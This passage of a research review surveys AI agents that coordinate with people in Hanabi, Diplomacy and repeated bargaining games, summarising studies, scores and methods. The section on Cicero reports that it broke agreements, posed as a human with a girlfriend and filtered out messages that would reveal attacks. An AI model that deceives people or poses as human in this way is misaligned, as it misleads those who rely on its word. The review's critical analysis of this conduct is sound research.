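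| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level-1 agents average almost 21 points without any conventions. Conventions add only about three more, and agents that develop private codes through self-play to gain those points score over 20 points lower when paired with a stranger.

Higher-level conventions are reproducible, but they don't suit every partner. When the partner mainly used colours to signal playable cards, the off-belief score rose from 18.74 at level 2 to 21.78 at level 4. When the partner used numbers instead, the score fell from 15.99 to 14.46.

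The method also depends on players taking turns. In the corridor, two walkers choose a side at the same moment and neither has a past move to interpret, so off-belief learning reduces to self-play and may settle on either side. Hu and colleagues can avoid this by putting the choices in an artificial order, but the order may then determine the result. They also note that people, unlike their agents, adapt to each other and create new conventions during a game.

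### Staying close to how people play

Neither Other-Play nor off-belief learning uses information about how people give hints. With enough recorded games, researchers can instead clone human players and train an agent as a best response to the clone, as in Overcooked. But the clone doesn't respond sensibly to moves that people never make, so the agent may learn strange moves that happen to improve the clone's play but confuse a person.

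Human-regularised learning tries to prevent this by penalising an agent for moving away from how people play. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, built their agent on a search technique called piKL, which Jacob and colleagues had introduced earlier that year and which other researchers have used among rivals in the board game Diplomacy. It chooses actions with probability

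P(a) ∝ π_h(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

Here π_h(a) is the "anchor", the probability that a model of human play gives to action a. Q(a) is the score that the search expects after a, and λ sets how strongly the anchor counts. In an invented example, a player has three options. Playing a card is the most popular with people, an ordinary hint is slightly better, and an odd hint that people almost never give is better still:

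| Action | Human probability | Expected score Q | P with λ = 10 | P with λ = 1 | P with λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play a card | 60% | 18 | 58% | 35% | 1% |
| Ordinary hint | 39% | 19 | 41% | 61% | 41% |
| Odd hint | 1% | 20 | 1% | 4% | 58% |

The agent acts almost exactly as people do when λ is 10, prefers the better of the two ordinary moves when λ is 1, and chooses the odd hint when λ is 0.25. People choose the ordinary hint 39 times as often as the odd one, so the odd hint's one-point advantage outweighs that preference only if λ is below 1/ln 39, or about 0.27. A larger λ protects the team if the search has overestimated how well a person will understand the odd hint.

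The full method, piKL3, uses this idea in three steps:

1. Model people of different skill. Hu and colleagues cloned human play from about 240,000 games on Board Game Arena, a gaming website. A clone tends to play like an average player, so they added regularised search to it and generated 250,000 new games, with λ varying around 1, 2, 5 and 10. A new model learned from these games and received the typical λ as an input. A high λ makes it play more like the original clone, and a low one makes it play like a stronger person.
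2. Train an agent as a best response to this model. The agent picks the action with the highest Q(a) + λ log π_h(a), which is the same trade-off as in the formula above. λ is only 0.1 here, so the human habit mostly decides between actions of nearly equal value.
3. Search again during the game. The anchor is now the agent from step 2, and λ is 2. The search overrules the agent only if its preferred move looks much worse than another, as may happen when a person does something it never met in training.

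The original clone averaged 19.72 points with a copy of itself. The improved model averaged between 21.81 and 22.66, depending on λ. The comparison agent, a plain best response to the original clone, scored 23.19 with that clone. The researchers take this high score with a mediocre partner as a sign that the agent may have learned to exploit the clone's flaws.

### Good with beginners, worse with experts

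In their first experiment with people, Hu and colleagues recruited players through Reddit, Discord, social media and other channels. Each of the 56 players in the results had one game with a human expert, one with the plain best response and one with piKL3. Their partners had random usernames, and the agents paused before moving to hide that they were programs. Losing all lives meant a score of zero. The averages were:

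| Players | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 2 newcomers | 0 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

When playing with a mixed group of strangers, piKL3 scored 2.64 points higher than human experts. This is limited evidence for the researchers' conclusion that piKL3 outperforms the experts, because the two scores have standard errors of 1.28 and 1.47. If the games are treated as independent, the lead is only about 1.4 times its own standard error.

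The ranking also depends on who takes part. Experts did far better with other experts than with either agent, probably because many of them follow the same few sets of conventions. Beginners did far worse with experts than with the agents, perhaps because the experts' hints assumed conventions that beginners don't know. Experts made up a quarter of the players. If they had made up more than about 55% and the group averages had stayed the same, human experts would have ranked above piKL3.

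The first experiment showed no clear difference between piKL3 and the plain best response. The researchers suspected that piKL3's advantage would show with stronger players, so they ran a second experiment with experts. Each expert played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents and knowing which was which. The experts averaged 22.23 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.21 over 111 games with the plain best response (p = 0.097). They reached a perfect score in 31.86% of games with piKL3 and 22.52% with the plain best response (p = 0.058). Both differences favour piKL3, but neither is statistically significant at the usual threshold.

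In the second experiment, experts scored several points higher with both agents than in the first, possibly because they learned the agents' habits over repeated games. The two experiments involved different experts and different payments, so this explanation is only a guess. The researchers had too few games to test the three steps separately, so the study doesn't show how much each contributes.

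### What people thought of their partner

A team's score may not reflect how the human player felt about the AI partner. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, a program with handwritten rules. Each of the 29 participants played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which.

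The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), though the study may have been too small to detect a difference of two or three points. But when people compared the agents directly, they preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better, felt that it understood them better and rated it the better Hanabi player.

Some people strongly preferred the agent they had scored lower with. The three participants who reached 24 points with the Other-Play agent all chose the most extreme answer in favour of SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot.

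Experienced players rated the Other-Play agent much lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations and knowing what usually follows, which doesn't work with a partner whose play they can't understand. One participant complained of the Other-Play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some people reported a low mental workload with this agent because they had given up on teamwork.

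The problem lay with the Other-Play agent rather than with learned agents in general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a larger study with 241 people, found that off-belief agents received some of the highest teamwork ratings, while Other-Play again rated low. Yet the Other-Play agent had the highest average score when paired with a varied pool of other programs, 16.40 against 13.54 for the level-4 off-belief agent. A designer who chose between the two by these scores would have picked the one people rated lower.

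Excluding an agent that moved at random, the correlation between the team's score with people and the teamwork rating was only 0.20. Obvious mistakes may matter more than the score. People could press a button when their partner's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent already had enough information to know that the card was unplayable.

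The 2025 study also estimates that discarding known playable cards 1 percentage point more often goes with a 9-point drop in the rating. That figure is unreliable because no agent except the random one made this mistake in more than about 0.5% of moves on average, so the estimate extends beyond the data. Most of the agents' measurements also come from games between programs, with one average per type of agent. The study has only eight types, and adding participants can't make up for that.

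### A shared test built from 147,000 human games

Experiments with people require many games because Hanabi scores vary widely, especially when a lost game counts as zero. In the first piKL3 experiment, scores had a standard deviation of 9 to 10 points. With that much variation, reliably detecting a one-point difference between two agents would take about 1,400 games with each.

Dizdarević and colleagues built human proxies for their Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge. Their data came from hanab.live, a website for Hanabi players, and included 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games. They released only 3,079 of these games, about 2%, so that other researchers have to work with little human data. The proxies remain on the challenge's server, where each agent gets one run of 1,000 games.

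The proxies began as clones, which lost all their lives in 71% of three-player games among themselves. The researchers then trained them further by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the original clone, and the rate fell to 0.27%. The trained two-player proxies average between 22 and 23 points with copies of themselves. They correctly predict 63% of people's moves in games held back from training, which is 3 to 8 percentage points less than the clones did. They give hints about as often as people do, and they have about as much information about a card as people do when they play it.

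The first leaderboard, from 2025, gives these average scores with the proxies:

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Best response to a clone (released games) | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
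| Clone (released games) | 2.12 | 3.31 |

Off-belief learning, which used no human games, came first in the two-player game. However, a best response to a clone trained on the entire data set reached 22.59, so human data helps if there is enough of it. That agent had an advantage, though, because its clone and the proxies were trained on the same games.

Fictitious Co-Play did well with people in Overcooked but much worse in Hanabi, even though its agent trained with 144 versions of 36 self-play partners. Self-play can produce so many codes there that those 36 partners may not have used anything close to the conventions people use.

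DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training for Hanabi, nearly doubled its two-player score when given a written description of the players' conventions. Even then, its median score was zero, so at least half its games ended with all lives lost. Since the average was 9.91, the other games must have averaged about 20 or more. The model could follow the conventions well enough to score highly, but it could not reliably avoid fatal mistakes. It played only 100 games because of the cost.

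*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models in teams of two to five. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, below the 18 to 23 the paper gives for experienced people. When two different models played together, they scored between what each scored with copies of itself. By contrast, agents trained separately through self-play often score very poorly when paired with each other. Language models are trained on much of the same human writing, which may lead them to interpret hints in similar ways.

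These results don't show how well the models play with people, because no people or human proxies took part. Teams also kept their points after losing all their lives, so DeepSeek-R1's average of 14.2 in two-player games can't be compared directly with its 5.43 on the challenge. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### What a human proxy can stand for

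The human games used to train the proxies all come from players who follow the H-Group conventions, a set of strategies developed by the hanab.live community. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that this doesn't restrict the proxies too much, because players mix and adapt the conventions. But a beginner who uses only some of the H-Group conventions still plays differently from a family that has made up its own. A high score with the proxies is good evidence that an agent can cooperate with people who play roughly by the H-Group conventions, but weak evidence that it can cooperate with anyone else.

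In the first piKL3 experiment, the ranking depends on who the partners are. The human experts would rank well above piKL3 if the test used only the expert players as partners, but below it if the test used only the beginners.

The recorded games may also overstate how well people play. None of the 1,858 released two-player games scored below 13, and they average 23.37. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 for pairs of people on the same website. H-Group players may be better than most, but missing games could explain part of the gap. According to *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), people online often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases the records. A proxy trained on games that went well has had little chance to learn how people behave when a game is going badly.

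Scores also depend on how the proxy was trained. The level-4 off-belief agent averaged 16.76 with the clone of Board Game Arena players and 21.04 with the H-Group proxies. The two sites attract different players, and the H-Group proxies had extra training that removed most of their fatal errors. Neither score estimates how well the agent would do with people in general.

Predicting moves in recorded games shows that a proxy resembles people when their partner is also a person who follows the conventions. But an unfamiliar agent will create situations that those games don't contain, such as a hint that makes no sense under any H-Group convention. A person might guess that the partner is a beginner, ignore the hint and play more cautiously. The proxy's memory lets it respond to its partner's earlier moves, but it learned to do this from conventional games and self-play, so it may not react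 as a person would.

The researchers left games between the proxies and real people to future work. Such games would help show whether the proxies react as people do. A stronger check would be to have people play with the agents on the leaderboard and compare the resulting ranking with the one from the proxies. Even if the two rankings by score matched, the proxies could not show which agent people would want to play with again.

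## Diplomacy: playing among people who have their own norms

Partners in Overcooked and Hanabi share one score. Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, has at most one winner, but players need each other's help to make progress. They have to decide whom to help, when to stop helping, and how to treat someone who broke a promise. Regular players share expectations about these choices, and an agent that never learned those expectations can lose even with excellent tactics.

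### Seven players and 34 supply centres

The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and the same number of units, and wins by controlling 18 centres. Every turn, each player writes one order per unit. The unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit, or carry an army across water. Then all players reveal their orders at the same time.

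All units are equally strong, so a lone attacker can't push out a defender. It needs support from another unit, which may belong to any player. A player who starts with four units faces at least 18 others, and two neighbours who combine their units can usually overpower a third who has no ally. So in practice, a player can't reach 18 centres without help from people who also want to win.

If nobody gets that far, a common scoring rule gives player i

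Cᵢ² / Σ Cⱼ²,

where C is a player's number of centres. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. The scores always add up to 100%, so seven equally good players average 14.3%. The game as a whole is zero-sum, but any two players can gain together at the expense of the other five, so their dealings with each other are mixed-motive.

In the full game, players negotiate in pairs through private messages, called "press", before they write their orders. No agreement is binding. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they signal with their orders instead, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit to propose an alliance.

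### More than one equilibrium

Self-play in games like this usually searches for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own policy. In a balanced two-player zero-sum game, an agent that plays its part of an equilibrium will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, so it doesn't need to know how people play.

This guarantee disappears with more players. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara each secretly name one of the others. If two of them name each other, they get 1.5 points each and the third gets nothing. Anna and Ben naming each other is an equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching and Clara can't break up the pair on her own. The other two pairings are equilibria for the same reason. Now suppose an agent that learned in self-play to name Ben takes Anna's seat. If Ben names Clara and Clara names Anna, the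 agent gets nothing, although naming Clara would have earned it 1.5 points. No policy guarantees the agent any points, since the other two players can always name each other.

Diplomacy players face many such choices at once. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that two allies who attack a third player must also coordinate where to attack, which unit moves and which one supports it. A support order works only if it matches the move exactly. An agent can therefore pick the right ally and a sound plan and still fail because its ally expected a different plan.

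### An agent that never saw a human game

The 2021 study tested this with DORA, an agent trained entirely by self-play. A player can have more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in one turn, too many to compare. One network therefore proposes a limited number of combinations for each player, and another estimates the value of the positions they lead to. DORA calculates an approximate equilibrium among these candidates, plays it, and trains both networks on the result. It also tries small changes to its best candidates and keeps those that do better, so it can find orders the first network would not have proposed.

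In a two-player variant, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall average was 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. But the guarantee for two players holds only for an exact equilibrium, and a program that the researchers trained solely to exploit DORA beat it in about 86% of games, even when DORA used extra search.

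The researchers tested the seven-player version only with programs. DipNet, which Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *No Press Diplomacy*, had learned to imitate players from more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot also learned from human games, but plans one turn ahead. In each test, one copy of an agent played against six copies of another:

| One copy of | Six copies of | Average score of the single copy |
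|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 3.2% or 7.5% |
| Agent that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored above the 14.3% average against DipNet but below it against SearchBot, the stronger of the two human-like programs. Weak play can't fully explain DORA's low score against SearchBot, because a single SearchBot did far worse among six DORAs. The clearest evidence of incompatible equilibria comes from two training runs that used the same algorithm and differed only in their random seed. Each resulting agent scored at most about half the average when surrounded by copies of the other.

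The agent in the last two rows used much the same learning method but began with networks trained on human games. The researchers got the best results when they kept using the original human-trained network to choose candidate moves, which limited how far the agent could drift from human play. This agent did very well among SearchBots and terribly among DORAs. Self-play can therefore greatly improve how an agent does among human-like players if it starts from human play, while the same training from a random start leads to a different way of playing.

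### Players who follow habit to different degrees

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplodocus, an agent that starts from a clone of human play and keeps using it as a reference. It uses the regularised search from Hanabi, in which λ sets how much weight human habit gets relative to the expected score. Each time Diplodocus simulates the other players' choices, it draws a λ for each player from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, with equal probability, so that it doesn't treat all players as equally bound by habit.

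In an invented example, people choose a familiar order 90% of the time and a better one 10% of the time. The formula then gives these probabilities that a player will choose the familiar order:

| λ | Familiar order costs 0.5 percentage points of score | Familiar order costs 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 85% |
| 0.01 | 85% | 6% |
| 0.001 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 45% | 23% |

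The agent therefore allows for players who stick to habit even when it hurts them badly, but it expects large mistakes less often than small ones. A model that only imitated human play would predict the familiar order 90% of the time in both cases.

Diplodocus itself plays with a λ of 0.0001 after the first turn, so it usually chooses the action it estimates will do best among such players. On the first turn it uses a larger λ, which makes its openings more like those of people. It uses the same kind of planning throughout its self-play training, where it learns to judge positions by what strong but human-like players would do next. The researchers trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low, whose simulated players had λ values of 0.0001 or 0.1, and Diplodocus-High, whose simulated players had values of 0.01 or 0.1. For comparison they also trained BRBot, an approximate best response to the clone.

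### Two hundred games with people

Bakhtin and colleagues then organised a no-press tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Every game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. Four agents played 50 games each. The ranking covers the 43 participants with at least five games and adjusts for the strength of their opponents and the countries they played:

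| Participant | Average score (± one standard error) | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 25% ± 6% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

DORA, which had beaten top players in one-on-one games, was roughly average among these players. Diplodocus was clearly competitive with strong players, but the margins of error are too wide to show that it was better than the best people, or even better than BRBot. Stronger evidence for modelling a range of players comes from games between programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29% against a varied pool and BRBot scored 18%, with standard errors of 1 percentage point.

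Players were anonymous, so nobody could recognise an agent and use its behaviour in earlier games to decide whether to trust it. To find out what regular opponents might think, the researchers gave three experts 28 games each to review, seven played by each agent, without saying which agent was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

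Their comments show which human expectations the agents missed. One expert noticed that DORA did not seem to allow for vindictiveness. As Turkey, it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack, apparently because attacking was not Russia's best move. BRBot offered support to everyone, which the same expert considered no better than offering it to nobody, since a signal of friendship means little if every neighbour gets one. Diplodocus-High often kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined it, and Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, sometimes before they could bring any benefit.

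However, the experts disagreed sharply about details. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while another called it very weak. They had reviewed different games, and seven games per agent may be too few for a stable judgement. They may also have different ideas of good play, in which case no single agent would suit them all.

### Cicero: messages tied to planned moves

In the full game, an agent also has to negotiate in ordinary language. Meta's agent Cicero, presented in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), combines a language model with a planner like that of Diplodocus. The link between them is the "intent", a set of orders for Cicero and for the player it is writing to.

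The records included 40,408 games with nearly 13 million messages, but the messages weren't labeled with intents, so the researchers had to infer them. They trained a model on games in which players seemed truthful, and used it to predict which orders the sender and recipient of each message would give if the conversation ended there. The language model then learned to reproduce human messages from the conversation, the board and these predicted orders.

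During a game, Cicero works as follows:

1. It predicts everyone's orders from the board and its conversations, using regularised search. The clone that represents human habit takes the messages into account, so a promise can change the prediction.
2. It chooses the orders that do best against these predictions, with a small bonus for orders that fit what it has said.
3. It forms an intent from its own planned orders and those it would like from the recipient. It considers only orders that the recipient is reasonably likely to give, and picks the ones most useful to itself.
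4. The language model writes a message that fits the intent. Filters discard messages that seem nonsensical, contradict the intent or would lower Cicero's expected score.

Cicero repeats the planning whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays its latest plan when the turn ends. In one position, Cicero was playing France and had offered England a truce. In one version England agreed, and Cicero predicted with 85% probability that the English fleet would withdraw, so it pulled back its own. In another England refused, and Cicero predicted an English attack with about 90% probability and attacked instead. In a third England accepted but also asked Cicero to vacate two centres. Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept its armies in place, because leaving would have made it too vulnerable.

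Experts checked unfiltered messages for 126 situations. They judged 93% consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% when the language model was given the board but not the plan.

From August to October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. This comparison overstates its lead, because when one of seven players averages 25.8%, the other six must average 12.4%. Equal players would each get 14.3%, and Cicero scored about 1.8 times that, which is still a strong result. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. None of its opponents' messages during the games showed that they took it for an AI.

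### Tactics or persuasion

A good score does not show that Cicero cooperates well, because Cicero may have won by moving its units better than its opponents did. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate its tactical skill from its skill at cooperating.

The first experiment was 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. Depending on the game, those three sent normal messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. The most effective kind gained a player about 0.2 supply centres over random messages, with a margin of error that included zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8. Messages therefore contributed little when Ciceros played each other, but this may not hold with people, who may respond to a friendly or clumsy message in ways that Cicero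 does not.

The researchers then ran 24 games, each with two to four people and with Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of the games, but this overstates its advantage over people because it held 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had been equally likely to win, Cicero would have won about 14 games.

To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues had people enter their planned orders before negotiating. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient's final orders included it and the original plan did not. People and Cicero tried to persuade others in about 8% of their messages. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts with other people, compared with 10.9% for Cicero's attempts with people.

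The result supports the view that Cicero negotiates less well than people, but part of the gap may arise because these players, unlike Cicero's opponents in 2022, knew that bots were taking part. By the end of a game, these players could usually identify the bots. A person might ignore a good proposal because it came from Cicero. Cicero was also hard to influence, as people persuaded it in only 8.6% of attempts.

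Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero accounts for how a message will affect orders in the current turn, but not how it will affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Its planner therefore doesn't represent what an ally is doing when they keep a promise that weakens their position this year to earn trust for later.

### Whether Cicero deceived its partners

Cicero's developers described its messages as "largely honest and helpful". *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems, disputes this. It distinguishes promises that were dishonest when made from promises broken later, and argues that Cicero made both kinds. In one game, Cicero broke an agreement by attacking Russia, then explained that it had expected Russia to betray it. In another, it posed as a person with a girlfriend.

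Cicero can give other players a false impression in several ways. It bases each message on its current plan but makes a new plan after every message, so a promise may match the plan when Cicero sends it and conflict with the orders it gives two minutes later. Nothing requires it to warn the other player. The filter that protects its expected score can also remove messages that would reveal an attack. Finally, the language model sometimes writes messages that don't match Cicero's intended moves, and the filters don't always catch them.

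Part of the disagreement is about what counts as deception. If deception requires a plan to mislead, Cicero is not being deceptive when it makes a promise it means to keep, even if it later breaks that promise. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) instead applies a definition based on what a system causes others to believe. It accepts that the developers aimed for honesty, but classifies Cicero as deceptive because the game penalises players who disclose hostile plans.

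Wongkamjan and colleagues used software that flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the flags were correct, and the software missed some betrayals, including broken promises of a general alliance. The rates are therefore rough, but they give no sign that Cicero broke its word more often than people did.

Players nevertheless suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. By their own account, they also lied to Cicero more often, marking as lies about 5% of their messages to it (273) and 2% of their messages to other people (45). Their suspicion may partly reflect Cicero's careless contradictions, which look like lies to someone who relied on what it said.

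Diplomacy's norms permit many lies. Players expect betrayal and may admire a clever one. But those norms don't obviously cover an AI opponent that pretends to be human. The league players in 2022 learned that Cicero was an AI only after the research had ended.

### Newer language models, mostly without people

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly had programs play each other. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to choose orders one unit at a time. They report that it outperformed Cicero using 1.5% as much training data, but a comparison with another program doesn't show how it would do among people. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, including messages, without special training. Larger models did best in their tests. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger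 Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 played a variant set in ancient China, with no human players.

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used only recorded human games. A language model labelled the messages for eight tactics, such as discussing a specific move, building rapport or apologising. Players who used more of any tactic tended to gain more centres that year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). This doesn't show that the tactics caused the gains, since players in a strong position may have more allies to talk to.

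When the researchers gave language models situations from these games, the models used a different mix of tactics than people did. Further training on human messages brought their mix closer to the human one. But even a model that matched the human mix exactly could make offers that people don't trust, because trust also depends on whether its moves match what it said.

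## Repeated two-player games: disagreement about fairness, and how people treat a machine

It is hard to tell why people stop cooperating with an agent in Diplomacy, because the game mixes tactics, negotiation and trust. Many researchers study cooperation in much smaller games, in which two players each choose repeatedly between two actions. Even in these games, the players may disagree about what is fair, and people may treat a program differently from a person who behaves the same way.

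### The prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 8 points if they cooperate and 5 if they both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. As in Bicchieri's version, a player who cares only about points will defect if the game is played once.

Repetition can change this, because players can respond to what happened earlier. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another one, and that the other player will cooperate until you defect and then defect for the rest of the game. If you always cooperate, you earn 8/(1 − δ) on average. If you defect from the start, you earn 10 in the first round and 5 in each later one, or 10 + 5δ/(1 − δ) on average. Cooperating is at least as good if

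8 ≥ 10(1 − δ) + 5δ,

which is true when δ is at least 0.4. Cooperation is harder to sustain if both players know which round is the last. Nothing they do in that round can affect a later one, so both should defect. But then they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the start.

The battle of the sexes has the same form as the choice between golf and the opera. In this version, a football fan gets 10 points and a ballet fan gets 7 if they go to the football together. If they go to the ballet together, the points are reversed, and if they go separately, neither gets any. Over many rounds they can take turns, which gives each an average of 8.5.

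Both games put the two players in symmetrical positions, which is rare in real bargains and makes a fair outcome easy to find. The players both cooperate in the first game and take turns in the second.

### One bargain with several fair answers

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied a version of the battle of the sexes in which the players' positions differ. Suppose that two companies have separately trained agents to negotiate for them, and that the agents can run a joint project in two ways. Plan A gives the first company 8 and the second 2. Plan B gives them 4 each. If the agents insist on different plans, nobody gets anything. (These payoffs are twice those in the original game.)

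| Agreement | Company 1 | Company 2 | Sum | Smaller share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 16 |
| Plan B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Toss a coin between them | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 18 |

Someone who thinks the fair agreement is the one that produces the most in total will choose plan A, while someone who cares most about the worse-off company will choose plan B. A third principle, which the mathematician John Nash proposed, is to choose the option with the largest product of the two companies' gains, which here is the coin toss.

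Economists call such a principle a welfare function. All three are impartial, because swapping the companies' names would not change the ranking of the agreements. Impartiality rules out some demands. Given a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second company would prefer (1, 11), but Stastny and colleagues point out that no impartial welfare function would rank it higher. If the second company held out for 11, it could hardly claim to be following a different idea of fairness.

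Normative disagreement arises when two companies train their agents on different welfare functions. Each company can then sincerely believe that its own agent is fair and the other is greedy. If neither agent gives way, both get zero in every round, although both companies would gain from either agent's plan.

Stastny and colleagues found that agents trained separately usually cooperated with each other in games with a single cooperative outcome, such as the prisoner's dilemma. In the bargaining games, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together when both used the same welfare function, and much worse when they used different ones.

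One of these games takes place on a grid with two coins. Both players must step on the "cooperation coin" at the same time to collect it, while only one of them can collect the "disagreement coin". Always taking the cooperation coin together produces the largest total, but one player gains more from it, so an agent that dislikes inequality will sometimes let the other player take the disagreement coin. An agent that maximises the total may treat this as a breach and punish it. A difference of principle can therefore set off retaliation even when neither agent is trying to cheat.

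### Agents that can follow more than one norm

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. They built one from an earlier algorithm based on tit-for-tat. That algorithm learns a cooperative policy and a punishing one, and switches to the punishing one when it detects a defection. The new version has a list of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one of them. If the partner's moves fit another function on the list, the agent draws again at random. It punishes only moves that fit none of the listed functions.

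If two such agents list the same two functions but start with different ones, they will match after an average of two draws, like walkers in the corridor who each give way half the time.

In the coin game, the researchers scored each pair from 0, when cooperation broke down, to 1, when play was ideal under at least one of the welfare functions. A pair in which one agent maximised the total payoff and the other disliked inequality scored 0.12. If one agent could adapt, the score rose to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which one. When the players' positions were swapped, the pair scored 0.92 without either agent adapting. So a difference in principle did not always prevent cooperation. The swapped arrangement probably worked because neither player claimed more than the other was willing to give.

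Flexibility has a price, which the two companies' bargain makes clear. Suppose that each company can build an agent that insists on its preferred plan or one that adapts. Ignoring the rounds lost at the start, two adaptive agents will settle on each plan half the time. The companies' average payoffs are then:

| | Company 2's agent insists on B | Company 2's agent adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1's agent insists on A | 0, 0 | 8, 2 |
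| Company 1's agent adapts | 4, 4 | 6, 3 |

If company 2 builds an adaptive agent, company 1 does better with a stubborn one, which earns 8 instead of 6. If company 1 builds an adaptive agent, company 2 also does better with a stubborn one, which earns 4 instead of 3. But if both build stubborn agents, they get nothing. The companies have moved the bargaining to an earlier stage, when they decide how flexible their agents should be.

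Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off is general. If each agent's policy is part of an equilibrium for its own norm, neither agent can earn more when the norms clash than it would have earned by accepting the other's norm. In this bargain, the limit is 4 for the first company and 2 for the second. An agent can exceed its limit with partners who hold other norms only by leaving its equilibrium, which makes it open to exploitation.

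No people took part in these experiments. The agents knew exactly what each outcome was worth to the other player, and the developers had listed the possible principles in advance. A person might follow a principle that isn't on the list, such as splitting the gains according to who did more work, and the agent could then mistake her fairness for defection.

### S#: choosing among strategies and sending short messages

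People can often avoid such misunderstandings by saying what they propose. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) built an agent called S# (pronounced "S sharp") that exchanges proposals with its partner.

They first compared 25 existing algorithms in repeated games with two players and two actions. Versions of tit-for-tat did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not across all the games. Only an algorithm called S++ was among the best on every measure, whether the game lasted 100 rounds or 50,000. S# is S++ with the ability to send and interpret messages.

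S++ works with a set of ready-made strategies, which the researchers call experts. Some propose a way of sharing the payoffs and punish a partner who departs from it. Others make the same kinds of proposals without punishing. The set also includes a strategy that secures the best guaranteed payoff and a simple learning algorithm. S# chooses among them as follows:

1. It calculates each expert's potential, which is the highest average payoff that the expert could achieve.
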